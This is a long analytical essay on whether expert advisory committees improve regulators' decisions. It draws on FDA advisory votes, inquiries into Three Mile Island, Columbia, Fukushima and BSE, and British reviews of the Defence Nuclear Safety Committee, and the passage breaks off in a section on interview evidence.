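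The FDA also writes the questions its committees vote on. In September 2021 its vaccine committee voted against a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for everyone aged 16 and over. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA then added a question about people aged 65 and over or at high risk, and the committee voted yes. When the agency widened eligibility in November, it did not reconvene the committee. Daval and colleagues counted a drug meeting as favourable if there was a favourable vote on any question. Under that rule, a meeting like this one would count as favourable even though the members had rejected the broader proposal.

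Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. In 2019 the FDA approved selinexor, a drug for multiple myeloma, after its advisers voted 8–5 to wait for the results of a trial. Vinay Prasad, then an academic critic of the agency, objected that 8.9% of patients had fatal side effects that researchers attributed to the drug. The FDA may have made a mistake, or the committee may have been too cautious about a drug for seriously ill patients.

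The committees may have been right about the 29 products that the FDA first held back and later approved, in which case patients waited unnecessarily. Or the FDA may have been right to insist on more data, and approved the products once it had them. BioWorld explains that the agency can ask a company for further studies, whereas a committee has to vote on the evidence it has.

The evidence of added value is better for the discussion before the vote. Canen and Iaryczower analysed transcripts of FDA meetings from 2007 to 2020 and found that presenters' answers to members' questions tended to be more informative than their prepared talks, and less favourable to the product. In their statistical model, cutting the time for questions usually made a committee's recommendations much less accurate.

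The same model estimated that seven of 15 committees had a better than 80% chance of reaching the correct recommendation and that four had a chance below 50%. Those four did badly mainly because of their members' preferences. Each was very good at either approving good products or rejecting bad ones, and poor at the other. But the model estimates which recommendations were correct from what presenters said, not from what later happened to patients. FDA staff may also have known the unwelcome answers before any committee member asked.

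The FDA could test whether a committee influences its decision or only predicts it by having reviewers record and seal a provisional decision before each meeting. If the final decision differed, the agency could examine whether the committee had changed it. To learn whether the change was an improvement, researchers would need to track how patients fared, using later trials, reports of side effects and drug withdrawals. They can do this for drugs the FDA approves against a committee's advice, but for drugs it keeps off the market, only further trials can show what patients missed.

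Researchers would also need a fair comparison with drugs that never went to a committee. The FDA says it consults its advisers on close calls, so the drugs they review might cause more problems later even if the advice was excellent. Sending a random half of borderline applications to a committee would solve this, but the FDA could no longer choose every case its advisers review.

### Safety problems after approval

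In *Does Advisory Committee Transparency Lead to Better Regulatory Decision Making?*, Gaffney (2013) summarises a study by Susan Moffitt, a political scientist at Brown University, of what happened to 565 drugs after the FDA approved them between 1986 and 2009. Committees had assessed 224 of these drugs. The FDA was 3.75 times more likely to consult a committee about drugs on its priority track, which is for major advances and for conditions with no adequate treatment. It was less likely to consult one after review deadlines were introduced.

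After adjusting for the drugs' underlying risks, Moffitt found that those reviewed by a committee were 2.5 times more likely to receive a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. Committee review may draw attention to dangers that would otherwise stay hidden, or the reviewed drugs may have been riskier in ways her adjustment didn't capture. We can't tell which from the number of warnings, because a warning can reflect either good oversight or a hazard that someone should have caught earlier.

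Agreement between a regulator and its committee does not guarantee that a drug is safe. According to Gaffney, the FDA's arthritis committee twice recommended approving Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller. The drug left the market in 2004 after researchers linked it to heart attacks, and by one estimate it had caused as many as 139,000 of them. A study that only compares votes with decisions would count Vioxx as a success because the committee and the FDA agreed.

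### Members with ties to industry

A legislative review found that many members of the arthritis committee had potential conflicts of interest. In 2007 Congress limited how many members with such conflicts could take part in FDA meetings. It lifted the cap in 2012, but BioWorld reports that few such members took part even after that.

Moffitt's study gives some support for keeping the number of waivers low. These waivers allow people with conflicts of interest to serve on a committee. Drugs had significantly fewer safety alerts after approval if no committee member had needed one. The Regulatory Review's *The Benefits of Public Advisory Committees at the FDA* notes that her sample of committees was small. Another possible explanation is that the FDA needs waivers most in new fields with few experts, where drugs may be more likely to cause unexpected safety problems whoever reviews them.

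Zhang and colleagues found no association between members' conflicts of interest and the FDA's disagreement with a committee. This offers limited reassurance, because if members with ties swung a vote and the FDA followed it, the result would count as agreement. Direct research on industry ties and voting is inconclusive. Canen and Iaryczower cite a 2017 study by Cooper and Golec that found mixed results.

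The usual objection to stricter conflict-of-interest rules is that they exclude the people who know most. When the FDA consulted on its committees in 2024, some respondents wanted tighter requirements for taking part, while others said the existing ones already kept certain experts out (Al-Faruque, 2024, *Stakeholders disagree over how to reform FDA's advisory committee system*). *FDA's Use of Advisory Committees* (3D Communications, 2024), a survey for that consultation, includes a former temporary member's recollection of being one of the few voters with clinical expertise in the subject. This is a single recollection from a commercial firm's survey, but it describes a real problem, because a committee without conflicts is of little use if its members can't follow the evidence.

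The consumer group Public Citizen told the FDA in *Comments at the FDA's Public Meeting* that it wants almost no waivers for voting members. Avoiding waivers would be easier for a common condition with thousands of specialists than for a rare disease where a handful of doctors have run all the trials. For the rare disease, the committee could question those doctors as witnesses without giving them a vote.

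In April 2025, then FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced limits on drug company employees serving on committees. This probably had little effect on votes. According to the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*, a committee's industry representative typically can't vote.

### The retreat of 2025 and the return in 2026

The FDA had been consulting its committees less often for years before Makary arrived. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How and when the FDA seeks outside advice on drug approvals* (2022) reports that committees reviewed 17 of the 29 new drugs approved in 2011 (59%), but only four of 46 in 2017 (9%). Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. They suggest the agency may have become more selective, wanted to avoid the cost, or turned to other sources of advice.

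In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from having panels vote on individual drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He called the meetings redundant and "a tremendous amount of work for the company and for the FDA". He wanted committees to take on broader questions, such as how trials of drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, should measure success.

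A congressional subcommittee once had a similar worry. According to a National Academies history, it deplored the FDA's "undue reliance" on committees and told the agency to rely mainly on its own staff. But it still wanted outside advice on difficult medical and scientific questions, which often arise with a particular drug.

Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, found Tidmarsh's reasoning "hard to follow" (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA moves to cut expert panel input on new drugs*). Other critics said the change would shield the agency's decisions from public scrutiny. That objection holds even if the meetings never change a decision, because they can make public trial results that would otherwise stay confidential. The 88% match is therefore not enough to show whether the meetings are redundant.

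While he was FDA commissioner, Califf said he wanted more meetings but less voting, because the agency mainly needs to hear members' reasons (AgencyIQ). Richard Pazdur, who led the agency's cancer work, continued to support votes. Dropping votes might improve the discussion, but outsiders would find it harder to notice when the FDA had overruled its advisers.

Within days Tidmarsh said he had "never said" the FDA would abandon the panels, and the health department called them "a critical tool" (BioSpace, *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms*). Meetings on individual drugs nonetheless stopped for nine months.

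BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports a count by the investment bank Jefferies. The FDA held seven meetings that year, compared with an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024. It went against the committee after three of them (43%), up from 16% of the time between 2020 and 2024. It approved two drugs after unfavourable votes and rejected one after a favourable vote. Seven meetings are too few to prove a change of attitude, because if the underlying rate were still 16%, three or more disagreements would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

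In 2025 the FDA also tried a different format, holding expert panels on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone treatment for menopause. Medical experts criticised the panels as one-sided. An agency that assembles a new panel for each topic can choose people whose views it already knows. It has some of the same freedom when it adds temporary members to a committee, but the permanent members normally serve for years and stay from one case to the next.

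The FDA resumed drug committee meetings on 30 April 2026, when its cancer committee considered two AstraZeneca products. The members voted 6–3 against one and 7–1 for the other. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official who attended, thought some members were fixated on whether the first drug helped patients live longer, although the trial wasn't large enough to establish that (BioSpace, *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*). In March, an FDA official had complained that too many members didn't prepare (Sutter, 2026, *US FDA Official Lists Adcomm Grievances, Then An ODAC Is Scheduled*).

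Makary left soon afterwards, and the interim leadership scheduled more meetings. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms* reports that the committee for gene and cell therapies had only four permanent members shortly before its July meetings on treatments for Duchenne and melanoma. The FDA could wait until two days before each meeting to name the other members. Members who join that late have little time to prepare and depend heavily on the briefing from the FDA and the company. On 30 September the agency began a nationwide drive to recruit committee members (FDA, 2026).

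A vote in July illustrates why the number of meetings matters less than who attends and what evidence they have. A committee on compounded medicines, which pharmacies mix themselves, considered whether to allow wider use of certain peptides. It backed two by eight votes to six, with one abstention (RAPS, *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*, 2026). Fidler (2026) reports in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that the panel narrowly supported four in total, despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or beneficial, and calls the result a victory for the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. If the FDA follows the advice, future studies will count the case as agreement.

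## What accident inquiries found about the panels already in place

When a drug regulator and its committee agree, it can take years to learn whether they were right. An accident at least proves that a hazard was real, and an inquiry can then use letters, minutes and witness testimony to work out what the experts knew beforehand.

Inquiries into four failures, two of them nuclear accidents, found three kinds of fault, often in the same case. Panels missed hazards, saw them but did not say so clearly, or gave warnings that the recipients ignored. Recruiting different members might help with the first fault, and publishing the panel's discussions might help with the second. Requiring recipients to respond helps only when the panel has given a warning.

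### Three Mile Island: advice with no deadline

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped through it. The operators thought from a gauge reading that the reactor still had plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Two weeks later President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny.

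The ACRS had reviewed the plant's application for an operating licence in 1976. It recommended further study of various possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before the plant began commercial operation. It had made the same recommendation for at least one other plant. NRC staff classed the advice as a "generic issue", meaning one that affected several plants, and NRC practice allowed them to finish licensing a plant without resolving such issues. The reactor received its licence two years later with the issue still open.

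The staff put the advice, without rejecting it, in a category where problems could go unresolved for years, and the committee had no right to demand an answer.

The advice was too broad for us to tell whether the studies would have prevented the accident, but they might have exposed a gap in the NRC's rules. Applicants had to analyse only accidents that began with a single failure, whereas several things went wrong at Three Mile Island. Circular reasoning had also kept the relief valve from being closely scrutinised. It was not classed as "safety-related" because a second valve behind it could block the leak, and the second valve was not classed as safety-related because the relief valve was in front of it.

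The committee did less well with a more specific warning. More than a year before the accident, Carl Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, analysed how the gauge could show a rising water level while the reactor was losing pressure. The Kemeny Commission found that his analysis had reached the reactor's manufacturer, the NRC and the ACRS, but that nobody had alerted the companies running the plants.

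The NRC had other clues that the committee might have used. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio interrupted emergency cooling during a similar incident. The NRC's published account listed it under "valve malfunction" and did not mention what the operators had done. An NRC inspector tried for about five months to get his colleagues to take the matter seriously. He then took it to two commissioners, who met him one week before the Three Mile Island accident.

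The Kemeny Commission noted that ACRS members worked part-time, generally met once a month and had a very small staff, so they relied heavily on NRC staff to follow up their concerns. Members also tended to concentrate on their own specialties, which made the review fragmented. Such a review was poorly suited to foreseeing an accident that involved a valve, a gauge, operator training and emergency procedures, because each might look tolerable to the expert reviewing it.

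Even so, the Kemeny Commission wanted to keep the committee and strengthen it. It recommended that members stay part-time, because full-time federal employment might compromise their independence and quality. It also wanted the committee to choose which applications to review instead of having to review them all, much as the NRC had proposed in 1975. In return, the committee would gain the right to take part in licensing hearings and to require a formal response to anything it submitted. Citing the commission in favour of fewer reviews without mentioning these powers would therefore give only part of its recommendation.

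Ten years later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989) set out what had happened to these proposals.

| Kemeny Commission proposal | Position in 1989 |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the committee's staff | Staff numbers had fallen since the early 1980s |
| Let the committee choose which applications to review | The NRC and the committee agreed, but the NRC dropped the proposal because it was receiving no new applications |
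| Let the committee take part in hearings as a party | Both bodies opposed it, fearing it would detract from the committee's independent, collegial role |
| Let the committee start the process of making a rule | The committee could recommend a rule, and the NRC had to reply within 90 days |
| Create a separate oversight committee reporting to the President and Congress | The President set one up in March 1980 and abolished it after its July 1981 report |

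Since April 1981, the committee has had the right to a reply from the NRC within 90 days when it proposes a rule. The NRC must also give reasons if it rejects or postpones the proposal. These requirements are much narrower than what the Kemeny Commission wanted, since the 1976 advice could have received a written answer only if the committee had recast it as a proposal for a rule. The NRC's November 2026 rule would abolish the 90-day right to a reply.

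GAO's *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*, which compared the inquiries into the accident, lists improving the ACRS's role among their recommendations, so the Kemeny Commission was not alone in wanting a better committee. The inquiries could not establish how many accidents the committee had helped to prevent, but the investigators evidently did not see its failure in this case as a reason to abolish it.

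### Columbia: a panel inside an agency that oversaw itself

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank and damaged the left wing.

The US Congress created NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire in a test capsule killed three astronauts in January 1967. The panel reviewed safety studies and operating plans, and it advised NASA. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains that up to four of the panel's nine members could be NASA employees, although few had been in recent years. Its support staff were mostly full-time NASA employees. The board seemed to doubt that the panel was independent in practice, writing that it "technically remains an independent oversight body".

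In 1996 NASA was handing much of the shuttle's daily operation to a single contractor. The panel reviewed the change that November and concluded that streamlining the programme had not created unacceptable risks. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board remarked that these "passing grades proved temporary". By 1999, after several close calls, another group of reviewers found that NASA was using past success to justify accepting greater risk and that its safety organisation was not independent enough.

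The panel may have missed the danger in 1996, or it may have looked too early to see it. NASA was still introducing the contract, and the board noted that the contract's effects took years to become apparent, so a single review at the start of the reorganisation could assess only the plan.

The panel later became much more worried. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had recently chaired it, told a congressional subcommittee that he had never been so concerned about the shuttle's safety. He blamed tight budgets and postponed upgrades, and said he was more worried about future flights than the next one. The board confirmed that NASA had rejected or deferred almost all the safety upgrades in a programme it had presented to Congress in 2000.

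However, none of the panel's best-known warnings was about foam. Over 22 years, shuttle managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. During *Columbia*'s last flight, they decided that the strike was harmless before engineers had analysed it, so they refused to seek images of the wing. Blomberg was right that the programme was declining, but a manager who heeded his warning would not have known to look at the wing.

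The board directed most of its criticism at NASA. It wrote that a sound safety process needed more independence than NASA had ever been willing to allow, despite nearly two decades of outside recommendations. In 1990, for example, government auditors found that NASA's safety offices got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Many of the agency's safety managers wanted central funding, but NASA hadn't introduced it by 2003.

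Some internal checks were independent in name only. One official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston held safety roles for the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters. He also ran a safety review before each launch, in which he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. An advisory panel could point out this conflict of interest but could not carry out the independent check itself.

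The board also said that NASA's own safety staff could either approve the programme's analysis without much thought or try to win an argument in a meeting where the other side nearly always had more information. Nine part-time advisers would have been at an even greater disadvantage.

The board therefore preferred reviewers with far more resources and authority. It admired the US Navy's submarine programmes, in which a separate technical authority controls the safety requirements and decides on exceptions. It also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that checks Air Force rockets before launch. The corporation had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches the corporation checked and 14.6% for commercial ones. These figures are weak evidence that checking helped, because the two groups might have used different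 rockets and had different budgets. They are even weaker evidence about a small committee, which couldn't do the same work.

The board cautioned, however, that extra protective layers add complexity and can cause failures of their own. It wanted someone independent to have the power to stop a launch, which a purely advisory committee can't have.

All nine members of the panel resigned in September 2003, the month after the board reported, amid criticism in Congress that the panel had been ineffective. Their resignations let NASA rebuild the panel, and a new charter that November required it to report every quarter instead of once a year. In 2005 Congress required the panel to send an annual report to Congress as well as to NASA's administrator, and to assess whether NASA was following the board's recommendations. Congress could act on the panel's reports by holding hearings or through its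 control of NASA's budget.

NASA built and flew the shuttle and also judged whether it was safe. No outside regulator existed whose work the NASA panel could duplicate, or that might have acted when NASA ignored the panel. *Columbia* is therefore good evidence that a committee is a poor substitute for a regulator, but it doesn't show how much a committee adds when a regulator is already in place. The closest parallel to the NASA panel is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which also advises an agency that largely regulates itself.

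The difficulty of turning a general worry into a decision does transfer to regulators. A regulator might also agree that a reactor fleet is ageing or that its inspectors are overstretched, and still have no specific reason to refuse the next application.

### Fukushima: two reviews, one set of assumptions

In Japan, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated reactors from within the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a second body in the Cabinet Office, checked NISA's work and could advise but not license plants. The prime minister appointed its five commissioners with parliament's consent. They worked full time, unlike most members of standing committees, and drew on panels of outside specialists.

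An operator that wanted to build a reactor applied to the industry minister. NISA examined the design and wrote an evaluation. The minister then had to consult the commission, whose specialists checked NISA's evaluation before he decided. Both bodies judged the design's safety using guides the commission had written, so if a guide left out a hazard, both reviews would probably miss it.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. A tsunami of about 14 metres then flooded most of its emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three reactor cores melted.

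The government had approved all six of the plant's reactors by 1972, six years before the commission existed, so the two-stage review wasn't responsible for the original choice of site. But the commission was responsible for later guidance on the two hazards that mattered most.

The commission's 1990 design guide stated that designers need not consider a long loss of all alternating-current power, because they could expect repairs to the power lines or generators. In practice, regulators and operators considered it enough for a plant to withstand 30 minutes without that power. At Fukushima, workers struggled for days to restore it.

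In the early 1990s, a working group at Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission studied long blackouts, which American regulators had already addressed in a rule. The inquiry set up by Japan's parliament, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), found that the safety commission told operators they need not consider the danger because it was improbable. The safety commission then asked the operators, who would have had to pay for any changes, to write the justification for leaving the danger out.

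**Tsunamis.** The commission revised its earthquake guide in 2006 and required plants to withstand even a very rare tsunami. The guide did not explain how to estimate one, and NISA let operators take years to reassess existing plants. In 2008 the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. It did not give NISA this figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. The commission may have missed the full tsunami danger mainly because the operator did not share what it knew.

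One of NISA's own outside advisers had warned it about the tsunami risk. According to the government's separate inquiry, chaired by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, the geologist Yukinobu Okamura asked at a meeting in June 2009 why the company had not taken account of a huge earthquake and tsunami in 869. NISA left the tsunami question for a later stage of the reassessment, which the company had not finished when the disaster struck.

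The parliamentary inquiry called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company. It found that the regulators and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could cut off all its power. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission, admitted to the inquiry that the guides were flawed. He said that officials had focused on explaining why Japan did not need the stricter measures adopted abroad.

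The commission also gave way to pressure from NISA. In 2006 it considered adopting international guidance on evacuation zones around nuclear plants, but shelved the idea after NISA objected that the change would alarm residents. Their correspondence became public only in 2012. The commission might have found it easier to resist if NISA had needed to object in public.

Shared guides, dependence on operators and private pressure all suggest that the two bodies were prone to miss the same problems. Each may also have made less effort because it relied on the other, but the evidence for this is weaker, because neither inquiry could determine how NISA's reviews would have differed without the commission.

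In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced both bodies. It has five commissioners and is attached to the environment ministry, so the regulator no longer belongs to a ministry that promotes nuclear power. One body now writes the rules, reviews applications and is accountable for the result. It can also apply new requirements to old plants.

The Japanese experience is evidence against second reviews in which both bodies use the same standards and depend on the same companies for information. The merger was not a judgment against second reviews in general. Parliament passed the law in June 2012, before either inquiry published its final report, and its most urgent aim was to separate regulation from promotion. The authority also has committees of outside experts, although they do not check every application.

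### BSE: how ministers used their scientists

The British case concerns a disease instead of an accident, and the panel's main problem was how ministers used its authority. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that vets first identified in British cattle in 1986. The agriculture ministry had to protect the public from unsafe food while supporting farmers.

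The government's first advisers on the disease were a small group chaired by the zoologist Richard Southwood. They concluded in 1989 that the risk to people was "remote", but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. In 1990 ministers set up the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), a standing committee of scientists, to advise the agriculture and health departments.

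Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led the public inquiry that reported on these events in October 2000. By then more than 80 people in Britain had died or were dying of a human form of the disease. His inquiry found that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials believed the risk was remote. But they were so anxious to prevent panic that they ran a campaign of reassurance, which he judged a mistake. They repeatedly cited the Southwood report as though it had shown that beef was safe, and left out its caveat.

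This misused the advice, but the advisers had made that easier. Southwood's group recommended keeping certain cattle organs out of baby food but did not properly explain why adults could go on eating them. If the group had set out its reasoning, readers could have seen how much of it was guesswork or depended on assumptions that later research might overturn.

SEAC also missed a risk in 1990, when it reviewed slaughterhouse practices and saw no need for further measures as long as workers followed the rules. That advice depended on workers removing all of the spinal cord, which can carry the infection, from every carcass. Machines then stripped the last scraps of meat from the backbone, so any cord left behind could end up in cheap meat products. In 1995 government inspectors found pieces of cord still attached to carcasses. That November SEAC advised ministers to end this use of cattle backbones,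 and they did so in December.

The scientists knew a great deal about brain disease, but the weak point was slaughterhouse practice. Another neurologist would probably not have helped, but a meat inspector might have questioned the assumption straight away. Once inspectors had supplied the missing fact, ministers changed policy on SEAC's advice within weeks, though the inspectors deserve most of the credit for finding the problem.

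Ministers also asked SEAC to settle questions that were not purely scientific. Deciding how much a country should spend to remove a small, uncertain risk is partly political, because it means weighing public health against farmers' livelihoods. When ministers said they were simply following the science, they avoided explaining how they had made that choice. The committee's reputation then depended on policies for which it was not accountable.

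This became obvious in March 1996, when SEAC told ministers about ten unusual cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, and said the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE. The government had no plan for this news, so it asked the committee what to do about beef, and SEAC had to produce recommendations almost at once. Ministers announced the probable link on 20 March. The public felt betrayed after years of reassurance.

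Phillips wanted committees to explain their reasoning in terms that lay people could understand, to be open about uncertainty, and to work in public as far as possible. He did not conclude that governments should rely less on outside scientists, but he thought departments needed enough expertise of their own to question the advice they received. Checking a committee's reasoning duplicates some of its work, but a department that can't do so may turn the committee's errors into policy.

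### Not seen, not said, or ignored

The table sorts the main hazards and warnings in each case. Some warnings came from people outside the panel that the inquiry examined.

| | Not seen | Seen but not clearly said | Said but ignored or postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | How the plant's several failures would combine | Michelson's analysis reached the ACRS, but no alert went to plant operators | The ACRS's 1976 call to study unlikely accidents |
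| *Columbia* | The danger from foam | — | Warnings about budgets and postponed upgrades |
| Fukushima | The full height of a possible tsunami | The commission studied long blackouts, then left them out of its guide | Okamura's 2009 question to NISA |
| BSE | Spinal cord left on carcasses | Southwood's reasons for protecting babies but not adults | Southwood's caveat that the group might be wrong |

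Some entries could go in a different column. NASA's panel may have known about foam strikes and accepted the managers' view of them, which would be more a failure of judgement than a failure to notice the danger. The Nuclear Safety Commission did address blackouts, but it gave operators the wrong advice.

Most of the ignored warnings were broad. The ACRS asked for more study of unlikely accidents, NASA's panel worried about the programme's decline, and Southwood's group admitted that it might be wrong. Officials could agree with all of these without changing anything. Okamura's question was more specific, naming an earthquake and a year, but NISA could still put it off because the reassessment had no firm deadline. A duty to respond would probably work best if it had a time limit and committees specified what they wanted done, at which plant and by when.

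A duty to respond to advice would not have corrected the error in the blackout guide, because the advisory body itself had made it. Someone other than the regulators and operators needed to see the working group's papers while there was still time to object, and publishing them in 1993 would have cost very little.

### The accidents that never happened

Inquiries investigate only the hazards that led to accidents. If a committee finds a dangerous valve and the regulator has it replaced, there is no accident and no inquiry to record the committee's work. Four inquiries that found a panel had failed are therefore not evidence that panels usually fail, just as a study of fatal crashes could not show that seat belts don't work.

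The bias can even make a good committee look worse than a poor one. Suppose a regulator misses 100 hazards and a good committee spots 80 of them. The regulator acts on three-quarters of the committee's warnings, which removes 60 hazards. Of the 40 that remain, the committee warned about 20 and missed 20. If each remaining hazard is equally likely to cause an accident, inquiries will find an ignored warning half the time.

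A dull committee spots 20 of the 100 hazards, and the regulator again acts on three-quarters of its warnings. This removes 15 hazards and leaves 85, including five that the committee warned about. Inquiries will therefore find an ignored warning about 6% of the time. Someone who read only the inquiry reports might conclude that the regulator ignored the sharp committee and listened to the dull one, although it acted on the same share of warnings from each. Fewer than half as many hazards remained under the sharp committee.

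Hindsight also distorts the record. After an accident, investigators know what to search for, and a committee that has written hundreds of letters has probably said something relevant. The ACRS's 1976 advice looks prophetic partly because it covered so many possible accidents. To judge the committee fairly, we would also need to know how many of its other warnings concerned hazards that never mattered, and how much it would have cost to act on them all.

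Near misses could provide a less biased sample, because investigators can study them even when nobody died. Examples include the interrupted cooling at Davis-Besse in 1977 and the foam that struck another shuttle shortly before *Columbia*'s last flight. After each event, a regulator could check whether and when its committee had raised the problem, and what the staff did next. The sample would still leave out hazards that the committee had removed completely, but it would include cases where a fix made after the committee's warning stopped a fault from becoming a disaster.

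## What British official reviews and closures show

British governments review their advisory committees on a regular schedule, so these reviews could record successes that accident inquiries miss. But reviewers have mostly asked whether ministers need independent advice, and have gathered much less evidence about what the advice changed.

### The three tests

Many British advisory committees are *non-departmental public bodies*, which do public work at arm's length from ministers. In April 2011 the Cabinet Office announced that each of these bodies would have a substantive review at least once every three years. Knight (2014) sets out the method in *Triennial Review Report*.

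Reviewers first ask whether a public body's work is still needed. They consider abolishing the body, moving its work out of central government, bringing the work inside the department, merging the body with another, setting up a new executive agency, or leaving the body as it is. A body that stays at arm's length should pass at least one of three tests: its work is technical and needs outside expertise, it has to be seen to be politically impartial, or it has to establish facts independently of ministers. In a second stage, reviewers check how the body is run.

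A committee of outside engineers passes the first test almost by definition. It could pass all three without ever changing a decision, because the tests concern the kind of work a body does, not its results. Considering a merger comes closer to checking for duplication, since reviewers must ask who else could do the job.

The Public Bodies Reviews Programme replaced the programme of "tailored reviews", which ended in 2020. Reviewers now look at efficacy, governance and accountability. Under the guidance, they also seek savings of at least 5% of day-to-day spending within three years.

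### The defence committee in 2014

The Defence Nuclear Safety Committee advises the defence secretary on the safety of Britain's nuclear submarines and weapons. In 2014 Peter Knight, an emeritus professor of quantum optics, reviewed the committee and a sister body that examines warhead research. The safety committee had nine members, including the chair, who each gave 12 to 16 days a year. It spent about £65,000 a year including travel, or roughly £450 to £600 for each day of a member's time.

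Knight found that both bodies passed all three tests and recommended keeping them as they were. Everyone he interviewed thought independent scrutiny was essential, and he treated that agreement as enough to rule out abolition. He also considered merging the two bodies but concluded this would save nothing, because the merged committee would need more members and would in effect work as two groups.

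The main complaint, made by some interviewees, was that the ministry did not give the safety committee's recommendations a timely "management response". The sister body had repeated some of its recommendations in later years, especially about the shortage of qualified nuclear staff. Knight took this repetition as a sign of poor follow-up. Neither body could require the ministry to respond by a deadline.

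Knight praised the safety committee's chair, its members' skills and its site visits. But his assessment of its effectiveness includes no example of a hazard it found or a decision it changed. This may be because the committee's annual reports, which he had read, were classified, and he could not have published much from them.

### The same committee in 2022

The next full review, in 2022, examined impact directly. According to the Cabinet Office summary, interviewees respected the members but found it harder to name anything the ministry or others had changed because of them, though they gave some examples of useful work. The reviewers also found some evidence of duplication among the ministry's expert bodies and committees, and suggested that the ministry consider simplifying them.

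An earlier document shows how such overlap can arise. The Ministry of Defence's *DNESB Assurance Report 2007* (2008) listed eleven significant issues in the defence nuclear programme and went to three bodies, including the safety committee. The three bodies can use the report differently, but if they all start from the same eleven issues, none of them is well placed to notice an issue the report missed.

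The ministry accepted nearly all the reviewers' recommendations and renamed the body the Defence Nuclear Safety Expert Committee. The table compares the new arrangements with those Knight described.

| | 2014 | After the 2022 review |
|---|---|---|
| Standing members | Nine including the chair, rising to 12 by 2022 | Five including the chair, with specialists on call |
| Who sets the year's work | The committee | The ministry, after inviting ideas from officials |
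| Routine reports go to | The defence secretary | The minister for defence procurement |
| Direct access to the defence secretary | Yes | Only for "emergent critical matters" |
| Scope | Nuclear safety, and security or environmental issues that could affect it | Nuclear safety, and environmental issues related to it |

### What the changes do to its independence

The most important change is in who controls the agenda. In 2014 the committee set its own agenda, but by 2022 it was choosing topics after discussion with senior officials. The reviewers recommended that the ministry drive the programme "in tandem with" the committee. The ministry replied that it "now directs" the programme, which is more control than the reviewers had proposed.

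There is a reasonable case for this, since officials are more likely to act on the answer to a question they asked, and slow replies were the chief complaint in 2014. The reviewers also wanted each recommendation from the committee's detailed studies to have a named owner and a deadline, and the people running nuclear sites to respond quickly after a visit. Those changes should make it harder to put off acting on the committee's advice.

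But the ministry can direct the committee only towards risks it already knows about. A committee that spends its year on the ministry's list will repeat more of the ministry's analysis and is less likely to find risks the list omits. The reviewers were right that the committee should avoid well-covered subjects such as skills, but the simplest way to find a neglected one is to let outsiders choose where to look. The ministry could keep most of the benefit of directing the committee by setting, say, three-quarters of its programme and leaving the rest to the members.

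Before issuing a recommendation, the committee must now also talk to the official who will receive it. This will catch factual errors and impractical suggestions, but it also lets the official try, in private, to talk the committee out of a criticism. The US reactor committee avoids this by not letting NRC staff comment on the substance of its draft letters.

The reviewers suggested that the committee could go to the defence secretary whenever it thought the ministry was not dealing adequately with a problem. The ministry kept this access for "emergent critical matters", which might not cover the chronic problems that officials find easiest to postpone, such as a staff shortage known about for ten years.

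If members still give 12 to 16 days a year, cutting the membership from twelve to five reduces the total time available from between 144 and 192 days to between 60 and 80. Specialists on call can fill some of the gap, but someone has to suspect a corrosion problem, for example, before calling a corrosion expert.

Changing who is appointed may make the committee more independent. Knight found that both bodies relied heavily on former ministry staff, and several of his interviewees wanted more former regulators. He also recommended that at least one person sit on both committees. The 2022 reviewers instead suggested avoiding members of other nuclear advisory bodies. Knight's approach helps the two committees avoid repeating each other's work, but the later one makes them less likely to miss the same problems.

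Members can still say what they think, but they have less control over what they examine. The public can't check how this works in practice, because the government's appointments page, *Defence Nuclear Safety Committee*, omits members' names for security reasons and the ministry says it cannot publish the annual reports. If the ministry steered the committee away from an awkward subject, outsiders would learn of it only if a member complained.

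### What interviews can and can't establish

Both reviews relied mainly on interviews and, to a lesser extent, on documents. Interviews are a good way to find faults in how a committee works because people can describe problems they experienced, such as waiting months for a reply or, for members, receiving papers the night before a meeting.

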